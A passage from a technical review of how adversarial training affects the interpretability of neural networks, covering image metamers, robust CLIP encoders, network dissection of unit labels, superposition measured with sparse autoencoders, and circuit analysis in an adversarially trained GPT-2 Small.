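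A control experiment by Feather and colleagues supports a real advantage for robust networks. When they added smoothness terms to the process of making metamers for a standard AlexNet, people recognized the results more often, but still less often than metamers made without those terms for an adversarially trained AlexNet. This finding concerns the images that a search usually finds, so it doesn't guarantee that two images with the same robust representation will look alike to people.

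The advantage also varies between robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG16 scored almost zero without a regularizer, while a robust DenseNet-121 scored 82.8%, although their accuracies under attack were similar (48.4% and 52.9%). On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored zero after a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The norm alone probably doesn't explain the zero score, since the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 networks of Feather and colleagues produced more recognizable metamers than the standard ResNet-50.

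### Transformers and robust image encoders

Reconstructions can be recognizable without adversarial training. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, matched the activations of several networks at once by switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers of single standard networks were unrecognizable, but those of a group of four standard convolutional networks were recognizable. Matching the whole group rules out images that suit only one network's peculiarities. The resulting image reflects what the networks have in common, so it is less useful for inspecting any one of them.

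Robust convolutional networks, as a group, also produced recognizable metamers. A group of four robust transformers produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks, so people might recognize more of the images, but the result suggests that a natural appearance is not reliable evidence that the layer has kept the object's identity.

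*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extends this work most directly to newer models. An image encoder such as CLIP's turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, which other programs can compare with captions or other pictures. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it to make its embedding more similar to a photograph's. The evidence again consists of pictures, in which the robust encoder's reconstructions have the right content and standard CLIP's are only noise.

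One of their training methods makes these reconstructions more relevant to the standard model than usual. Starting from the standard encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, it trains a robust encoder φ to minimize

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

The robust encoder learns to give an attacked photograph the embedding that the standard encoder gives the clean one. To the extent that it succeeds, inverting the robust encoder helps show what the standard embedding of a photograph contains. But this inversion doesn't show how the standard encoder responds to unusual images, on which the two encoders can differ greatly.

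CLIP's text encoder may benefit similarly. In examples from *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), captions reconstructed from a robust text encoder's embeddings had fewer missing words than those reconstructed from the standard encoder's.

Croce and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on synthesizing images. In the NIGHTS dataset, people judge which of two images is more similar to a third. The standard CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 matched their choices 85.1% of the time, and its robust version 91.1%. For the larger ViT-L/14, the match rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, and for DINO, an encoder trained without captions, from 90.2% to 90.9%. These gains can't come from the choice of starting image or regularizer, so they support the view that adversarial training brings an encoder's measure of similarity closer to human judgment.

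## What individual units detect after adversarial training

Network dissection examines individual units, whereas inversion and similarity tests treat a layer as a whole. It labels each unit with a concept, such as "dog" or "striped", by checking which parts of annotated photographs activate it. Three groups have counted the units of each kind in standard and robust networks, and each found more units for simple features, such as colours or textures, in the robust networks. Most of the robust networks also had fewer units for objects. This could mean that adversarial training destroys interpretable units, or that it replaces them with simpler ones that are easier to understand.

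### Labelling a unit by overlap

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a set of images with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to marked regions, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
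2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and part of the concept by the number that are either.
5. Give the unit the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

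The score is called intersection over union (IoU). With $M_k(x)$ for the active pixels of unit $k$ in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels labelled with concept $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} .$$

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, dogs cover 200, and 60 pixels are in both. The union has 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25, and the unit counts as a dog detector.

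The second step keeps real scores low, so a threshold of 0.04 is stricter than this example suggests. Every pixel in Broden has one of the 11 colour labels, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, all of them in that colour, its IoU is about 0.005/0.09, or 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't get a detector. A unit can therefore score low even if it is active only on its concept, because it covers little of that concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of labelled units but not how networks rank.

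Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels by showing people the 15 images that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, and asking whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted regions. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted descriptions written by other people more often, for 91% and 82% respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures.

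### Object detectors under attack

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether units that seem to detect objects still do so on adversarial images. They made ten adversarial versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each aimed at a different wrong label, and found the images that most activated each unit. One unit of a standard VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, and not to the real birds.

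They concluded that such units respond to patterns associated with a particular output rather than truly detecting objects. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the experiment, because an attack can change the label only by changing activations that the label depends on, so some units had to respond wrongly for it to succeed. The experiment does show that a unit's name is reliable only for the kind of images used to choose it.

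Dong and colleagues then retrained the networks on original images $x$ and adversarial images $x^*$ together, with the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x^*)+\beta\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|_2^2 .$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss and φ is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer. After this training, the ordinary and adversarial images that most activated a unit showed similar content. In the standard ResNet-18, the distance in activations between adversarial images and ordinary images of their true class was on average 1.34 times the distance between those ordinary images. In the retrained network, the ratio was 0.98.

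The last term of the loss directly rewards this agreement, so the result partly reflects what the network was trained to do. The test was also easy, because the adversarial images came from attacks on the original networks. The retrained ResNet-18 classified 46.4% of these images correctly, but its accuracy was only 3.6% under a single-step attack of 5/255.

A shorter version with the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), attacked each network separately. It scores a unit's consistency by the classes of the images that activate it:

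$$\mathrm{consis}(n)=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,a_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of those images in class $i$, and $a_{ij}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the two classes get further apart in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of related meanings. A unit whose images are spread evenly over $n$ unrelated classes scores $1/n$. For ResNet-18, the average score on the full set of images was 0.0261 before retraining and 0.0251 after, which corresponds to about 38 and 40 unrelated classes. On adversarial images it rose from 0.0133 to 0.0206, or from about 75 classes to 49. Adversarial training therefore left the units about as mixed as before on ordinary photographs, but made them less erratic under attack.

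The table shows the percentage of units with a texture or object label from network dissection, first for the standard network and then for the adversarially trained one.

| Network | Textures, real images | Objects, real images | Textures, adversarial images | Objects, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 13.3 / 20.7 | 17.2 / 16.4 | 12.1 / 18.8 | 10.2 / 11.3 |
| VGG-16 | 11.9 / 18.0 | 34.6 / 30.9 | 2.9 / 14.1 | 6.4 / 17.4 |
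| ResNet-18 | 12.7 / 21.3 | 33.8 / 33.8 | 4.3 / 15.0 | 6.1 / 6.8 |

The texture units in the adversarially trained networks mostly survived the attack, but the object units did not survive nearly as well. In ResNet-18, the share of object units still fell from 33.8% to 6.8%. The claim that adversarial training makes units consistent is therefore much better supported for textures than for objects. These networks were trained on single-step attacks, which are weaker than PGD, so stronger training might have protected the object units better or left fewer of them.

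On real images, the share of texture units rose by six to nine percentage points, while the share of object units fell slightly or stayed the same. Summed over all six categories, the share of labeled ResNet-18 units rose from 57.5% to 69.8%. By this count the network became more interpretable, although its clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.0%.

### From dogs and cats to sky and ceilings

PGD training with an L2 budget of 3 had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues dissected their standard and robust networks at many depths, covering 1,152 units in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50. The robust AlexNet had 117% more colour units than the standard one, 7% more texture units and 28% fewer object units. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour units, 34% more texture units, 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer units for parts of objects. ResNet-50 followed the same trend.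 Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% to 15% of all units shifted to colours and textures, with the largest changes often in the higher layers. (They compared counts between networks, so these figures don't trace individual units from one role to another.)

The remaining object units also had labels for simpler objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog units, 13 fewer cat units and 11 fewer person units than the standard one, but 40 more sky units and 12 more ceiling units. Sky and ceilings are mostly large smooth surfaces, and a unit that responds to any pale, even area could easily get either label. The count of object units may therefore understate how far the robust network has moved towards simple features.

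Units in the robust networks also responded to fewer kinds of input. Chen and colleagues counted the concepts that each unit matched with an IoU of at least 0.01. The average was 14% lower in the robust AlexNet than in the standard one (22.43 versus 26.07), and ResNet-50 showed a similar trend. The difference was easier to see in the photographs that activated units labelled "striped", which included curly patterns and dog faces in the standard AlexNet but were edges, vertical bars, grids and zebras in the robust one.

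Chen and colleagues also measured the smoothness of the filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. They used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is lower for smoother filters. After adversarial training, the average fell from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. First-layer filters were smoother in the robust versions of all three architectures.

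One hypothesis is that smooth filters make a network robust by blocking pixel-level noise. The robust AlexNet supports this idea. Adding random noise to photographs hardly changed the smoothness of its first-layer activation maps, and the network classified 56.0% of noisy photographs correctly, compared with 10.8% for the standard version. But smoother filters alone evidently don't make a network resistant to noise. The robust GoogLeNet also had smoother filters, yet it classified only 26.6% of noisy photographs correctly, compared with 56.4% for the standard version. The figures for ResNet-50 were 33.6% for the robust version and 45.7% for the standard one. Both versions of each network had classified the original photographs correctly.

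The shift from objects to textures also occurs without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues dissected a ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs, in which an algorithm replaced the natural textures with random ones. This network also had more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than a standard ResNet-50. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed the change. Adversarial training and stylized images both make fine natural texture a less reliable cue, so many of a standard network's "dog" units may depend on textures such as fur.

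### Removing units one at a time

The robust networks relied less on texture than the standard ones, even though they had more texture units. Chen and colleagues tested both on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the networks chose either the shape's class or the texture's class, the robust ones chose the shape's about 67% of the time and the standard ones about 25%.

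To find out how individual channels contribute, Chen and colleagues set each one to zero in turn and ran the cue-conflict images again. A channel's Shape score is the number of images that the network classified by shape with the channel intact but labelled differently without it. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally classified by texture.

One unit in the standard AlexNet had the texture label "spiralled", with an IoU of 0.057. Removing it changed 18 shape decisions and 22 texture decisions. It responded most to photographs of circular things such as car wheels and clocks, so it helped the network recognize the shape of a clock. In the robust AlexNet, a unit with the texture label "banded" helped with both the shapes and the textures of knives and bottles. The corresponding counts for this unit were 17 and 19. Chen and colleagues conclude that Broden's categories need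 relabelling and should include simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes. Broden has no label for a straight edge, so a unit that detects part of an outline may be labelled "striped".

They also found that texture units in the standard AlexNet had an average Texture score almost twice their Shape score, while the two scores were about equal in the robust version. They infer that the standard units strongly favour texture, while the robust units detect low-level features useful for both texture and shape.

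The scores are raw counts, however, and each network classified different numbers of images by texture and by shape. The standard AlexNet classified about 2.8 times as many images by texture as by shape. If removing a unit disturbed the same fraction of both kinds of decision, its Texture score would be 2.8 times its Shape score, so the observed ratio of almost 2 doesn't show a preference for texture. The robust AlexNet classified about 1.9 times as many images by shape as by texture, so equal scores mean that removal disturbed a larger fraction of its texture decisions. The ablations do show that "texture" units contribute to recognizing shapes, but they are weak evidence that adversarial training made specialized units more general.

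### Missing class detectors

In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) compared a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a robust one, which was trained using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The standard network had 94.29% clean accuracy. The robust network had 83.42% clean accuracy and 50.00% accuracy under a PGD attack.

Khan and colleagues labelled units with CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need images with marked regions. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), CLIP first scores how well each image in a test set matches each word on a list of concepts. The method then gives each unit the word whose pattern of scores across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activations. Khan and colleagues used Broden's images and concept names, and counted a unit as interpretable if the similarity passed a threshold.

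The following counts are for the last block of convolutional layers, just before the classification layer.

| Label | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Any colour | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also had fewer interpretable units for objects, scenes and parts in general. Khan and colleagues report that the pattern held across several trained models. The two networks looked more alike early in training. They began to diverge after the fifth pass through the data, when the standard network shifted to higher-level concepts while the robust one continued to rely on colours.

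Dogs, cars and cats are among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so many units in the standard network almost identified the class before the classification layer. The robust network still recognized most of these animals and vehicles. In a ResNet-18, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the last block's average activations, so some combination of the robust network's units must indicate a dog, even though the dissection found few single units that do.

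Attacks may themselves push adversarial training to remove object detectors. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a standard ResNet-152 and ranked its units by how much the attack changed the regions where they were active. In most comparisons, the most sensitive units had significantly higher IoU scores than randomly chosen ones (p < 0.05), especially in deep layers, where object and part units are common. When an attack changed a prediction from table lamp to studio couch, lamp units became less active and sofa units more active. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) similarly reports that successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of units important for the true class and raised those of units important for the wrong one.

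If an attacker can easily switch a unit that detects objects on or off, adversarial training would tend to weaken that unit or replace it with something harder to disturb. Khan and colleagues similarly suggest that objects, scenes and parts depend more often on fine patterns that L-infinity noise disrupts, while colour is more resilient. A weakness in the evidence from Xu and colleagues is that they averaged each unit's IoU over all concepts, so a unit that overlaps slightly with many concepts can outscore one that matches a single concept well.

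A robust network doesn't necessarily lose its class detectors. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which making units more selective for particular classes could improve robustness to gradient-based attacks.

### Fewer interpretable units or simpler ones?

PGD training reduces interpretability if that means having units that match human concepts such as "dog". Khan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms a network's ability to detect higher-level concepts, and suggest this as a cause of the network's lower accuracy. A person inspecting the standard network could trace a wrong answer to active dog units. In the robust network, they might find only active units for brown, white and smooth surfaces, and would still have to work out how these together indicate a dog.

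The other interpretation is that simple units are easier to understand. The label "brown" may describe a colour unit almost completely, while "dog" may leave out a unit's dependence on fur or its response to some unrelated object. Chen and colleagues found that robust units match fewer concepts, which supports this interpretation, though the 14% difference is modest. Khan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both suggest that general, low-level features could explain why robust networks transfer better to new tasks. But features useful for many tasks aren't necessarily easy for people to understand, and in the human experiments, people who saw photographs that activated a unit had no clear advantage with the robust ResNet-50.

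These two readings can both be right, since one is about how a single unit behaves and the other is about how to explain a whole decision. Simpler units may be easier to name, but the network must combine more of them to produce an answer.

Dissection can't show whether a concept that lacks a detector is also missing from the network. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, which replaced its 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, and a network adjusted for the rotation would give identical answers, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Adversarial training could likewise have spread "dog" across several units instead of removing it. Methods for finding distributed features are better suited to testing this.

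As in the human experiments, lower accuracy could explain part of the difference. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that deeper and more extensively trained standard networks had relatively more high-level concepts in their last layer. Khan and colleagues followed a standard network as it trained on photographs of places and found that its units detected lines and textures first, then objects and scenes. A robust network might resemble a standard one that stopped learning early. However, Bau and colleagues found that object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet did not start as texture detectors. A standard network stopped early in training would be a useful control here too.

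The labels also depend on the labelling method. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied network dissection and CLIP-Dissect to the same ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Network dissection tended to produce concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect tended to produce abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic" for some units. CLIP-Dissect also compares whole images, so it can't distinguish a unit that responds to a dog from one that responds to the grass around it. Counts from Khan and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues therefore aren't comparable. The differences between standard and robust networks within each study are more trustworthy, because each study labelled both networks with the same method.

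Even a correct label is weak evidence of what a unit does for the network. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing it leaves the network unable to use the concept. He finds the evidence for both conditions weak. Bau and colleagues' best examples have an IoU of about 0.3, and as many as 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane". In a follow-up experiment he cites, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

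The low IoU is less of a problem than it looks because the 0.5% threshold limits how high it can go, but the objection about removal applies to every count of detectors above. If deleting all 15 dog units from the standard ResNet-18 hardly affected its recognition of dogs, their absence from the robust network would matter little for understanding how the robust network decides. Chen and colleagues' ablations don't settle this, because they removed only one channel at a time and counted losses by shape and texture instead of by the concept in the unit's label.

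## Superposition, sparse autoencoder features and circuits

A concept may lack a unit of its own because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and so can't give each one a separate unit. Superposition may also be one reason that adversarial examples exist. If attackers exploit the overlap between features, adversarial training should reduce that overlap, which would make robust networks both harder to fool and easier to inspect.

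### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features. It can represent each feature as a vector of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. To store an input, the layer multiplies each vector by its feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of this sum with the feature's vector and replaces a negative result with zero.

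The inner product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the input perfectly. If the first two features are both active with a value of 1, their readings are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

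Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks of this kind. With the arrows as the columns of a matrix $W$, the network computes

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),$$

and training adjusts $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the output $x'$ matches the input $x$. The sparser the features, the more of them the network stores. The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/n$, which is the sum of all squared weights divided by the number $n$ of hidden units. A stored feature has an arrow of length about 1 and an omitted one has a length near 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features.

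### How small overlaps add up

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units. If such a network stores all 100 features as arrows of length 1, spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared inner products of one arrow with all 100 arrows add up to 100/20 = 5. The arrow's product with itself accounts for 1, leaving 4 for the other 99, so a typical overlap is about 0.2, positive or negative. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, and negative constants in $b$ can suppress the small false readings they cause for other features.

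An attacker can choose the sign of every change so that the false readings add up. With an L2 budget of ε, changing only the target feature moves its reading by ε. Spreading the budget over all 100 features, in proportion to their overlap with the target, moves the reading before the ReLU by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j\langle v_i,v_j\rangle^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt5\approx2.24\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $v_i$ is the target's arrow. The other 99 features supply 80% of this effect, although each changes by only about 0.09ε. In this even arrangement, the attacker's greatest effect grows with the square root of the number of features per dimension.

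Gorton and Lewis think this could also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The attack slightly changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. In a deep network, the attacker can do this at every layer, so the errors accumulate.

### Objections to the first evidence

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack rose with sparsity and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They predicted that robust models would perform worse, because such models would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's L2 norm.

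Critics objected that this was only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to work with.

They also objected that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU classifier without bias terms quadruples the measure but leaves every classification the same. This doesn't undermine the toy result, because the toy network uses the same matrix $W$ to store and read features, so doubling $W$ would quadruple the readings and spoil the reconstruction. But the objection rules out using the measure on ordinary classifiers.

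The third objection is that if narrow layers have more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of equal size and performance, but experiments from 2022 found the opposite. Defenders of the hypothesis replied that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition. The critics answered that a narrow layer must still pack more information into each neuron if it passes on as much as a wide one. The disagreement depends partly on whether superposition describes single layers or whole networks. Depth also changes many other things about a network, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

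### Changing the overlap on purpose

To test for a causal link, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks, varying the share of active features from 100% to 10%. They attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except in a range of sparsities where features formed opposite pairs. Activating one feature in such a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

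Changing sparsity also changes the data and the number of stored features, so this experiment doesn't fully answer the first objection. A second experiment kept sparsity fixed and trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the one pair of networks examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

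Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a more specific prediction about the direction of attacks. In their synthetic task, each input contains amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The correct label of an attacked input is therefore always known. A linear network squeezes the input through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The L2 attack that most raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

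$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the bottleneck and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class $c$. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with zero for random directions.

When the bottleneck had one dimension per class, the classes had perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attacker could change the prediction only by changing the input so that it really contained the most evidence for another class. Adding classes without widening the bottleneck steadily lowered accuracy under attack. These results are the clearest evidence that superposition alone can create adversarial examples.

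Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks before the last layer of vision transformers. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also changed the scores for horse and ship, as predicted from the overlap between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

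Part of this match follows from the design. Each score is an inner product with the bottleneck's activations, so once an attack moves the activations from truck towards car, the overlaps determine what happens to every other score. In two dimensions, the activations have few other ways to move. Attacks still succeeded when the bottleneck had ten dimensions for ten classes, where the overlaps explained little. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

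### Which features a robust network drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops storing features that an attacker can easily change. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as stored if its column of weights had a length of at least 0.01. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels tested.

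To find out which features disappeared, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. At the two highest levels, the standard networks kept all 100.

The weak features were very likely to disappear. At the highest of the four sparsity levels, the attacker could move an input by a distance of about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. Omitting a weak feature also adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Adversarial training removes the weak features for the same reason as in Tsipras's problem. The experiment shows that removing weak features can reduce superposition, but not that the features of real networks divide as clearly into strong and weak.

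The result is also limited to four sparsity levels, all in the range where the effect consistently appears. Elimadi excluded levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of network dropped most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where both stored all of them.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with the others. This result is less convincing because the calculation first rescales the weights. A dropped feature has almost no weight left, so its rescaled direction is weak evidence of how the network would have stored it.

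### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate superposition with sparse autoencoders. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time to reconstruct a layer's activations. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error. (The layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of a ResNet-50, so either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong.)

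They interpret the smaller error as a sign of less superposition, and say they can think of no other change that would cause it. Alternatively, a robust network might have just as many overlapping features but concentrate more of its activity in a few strong ones. An SAE limited to eight features would then have a smaller error even though the overlap was the same.

They also found that attacked images activate more SAE features than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. The increase could occur because the attack exploits many overlaps between features, but an SAE trained on ordinary activations might also need many features to reconstruct any unfamiliar pattern.

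Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by how evenly an SAE's activity is spread. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all activation, added up over many inputs, the number of effective features is

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share neurons. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

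The experiments used PGD to train small networks and ResNet-18s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many, though fewer in narrower networks.

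Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from networks short of capacity. Some networks became more robust as their feature count rose, which the researchers consider evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

### Do the results conflict?

These experiments count different things, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

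| Work | What it counts | Networks | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Squared weights per hidden unit | Toy networks | Falls |
| Gorton and Lewis | SAE error with a fixed number of active features | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Falls |
| Elimadi | Input features with non-negligible weights | Toy networks | Falls |
| Bereska and colleagues | How evenly activity is spread over SAE features | Small networks and ResNet-18, up to ten classes | Rises or falls |

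More features don't necessarily mean more superposition. If adversarial training raises the number of effective features in a 512-neuron layer from 100 to 200, the layer still has more than two neurons per feature, so the features don't need to overlap. The increases that Bereska and colleagues found in wide networks may also have left fewer features than neurons. The ratio of feature counts before and after training can't show whether a layer has more features than neurons.

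The networks in which the other researchers found a decrease were also short of capacity. A toy network has only 20 hidden units for 100 features, and an ImageNet network has to distinguish 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues' rule predicts a decrease in both cases, so the studies' results are more consistent with each other than their conclusions are.

The general claim remains disputed. If a network can gain features as it becomes more robust, adversarial training doesn't always work by discarding them, and a robust network won't always have fewer features to inspect. Applying both SAE measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

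### A robust version of GPT-2

A shorter list of features helps an inspector only if the computation that uses them is also simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, so the attack perturbs the embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token. It takes ten PGD steps and limits the perturbation's L2 norm to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding's length. The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any real token, so robustness to them isn't the same as robustness to reworded text.

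Every model started from the same trained GPT-2 and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. One received ordinary training, and six trained on a mixture of clean and attacked text, with different attack budgets and proportions of attacked text. Elimadi had first tried training from scratch, but the standard model failed to learn the main test task. A robust version trained on single-step attacks also failed under PGD, with a loss of 24.70, compared with 1.20 under the attack used in training.

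The main task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model is correct if it gives the right name a higher logit than the other name. All seven models were correct on at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts.

Four of the six adversarially trained models also passed a check for gradient masking, which required their losses under single-step and ten-step attacks to be nearly equal. Elimadi chose the most robust of these for the main comparison. The attack raised the standard model's loss by 1.642, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5.2 (geometric average). It raised the robust model's loss by 0.362, a factor of about 1.4.

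| Measure | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.1601 | 1.1293 |
| SAE features active on the IOI prompts | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of attribution | 343 | 276 |

Each SAE had 12,288 features, about 32 of them active per token, and reconstructed the activations entering the model's eighth block. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, a small difference but consistent over three training runs of each SAE. With all activation vectors scaled to the same length, the difference was about 12%, so smaller activations don't explain it.

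Elimadi also measured the activations without an SAE and found that more of their variance lay in a few directions in the robust model. This supports the claim that the robust model's activations are simpler. It also fits the alternative explanation for the ResNet-18 results, that the SAE does better because activity is more concentrated, whether or not the features overlap less.

The feature counts cover the positions of the names and the last token of each prompt. Attribution estimates each feature's effect on the answer by multiplying the gradient by the change in the feature when the two names swap places. The robust model needed fewer features to reach 90% of the total attribution because it had fewer active features. Its attribution was not more concentrated, since the features it needed were a slightly larger share of its active features (23.1%, compared with 21.3%).

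How much these features reveal depends on how stable they are. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording sentences, in language models from five families. For an SAE on standard GPT-2, swapping in a single well-chosen synonym left about 11 of the 20 unchanged on average, and a full paraphrase left four or five. Other models' features were often more stable.

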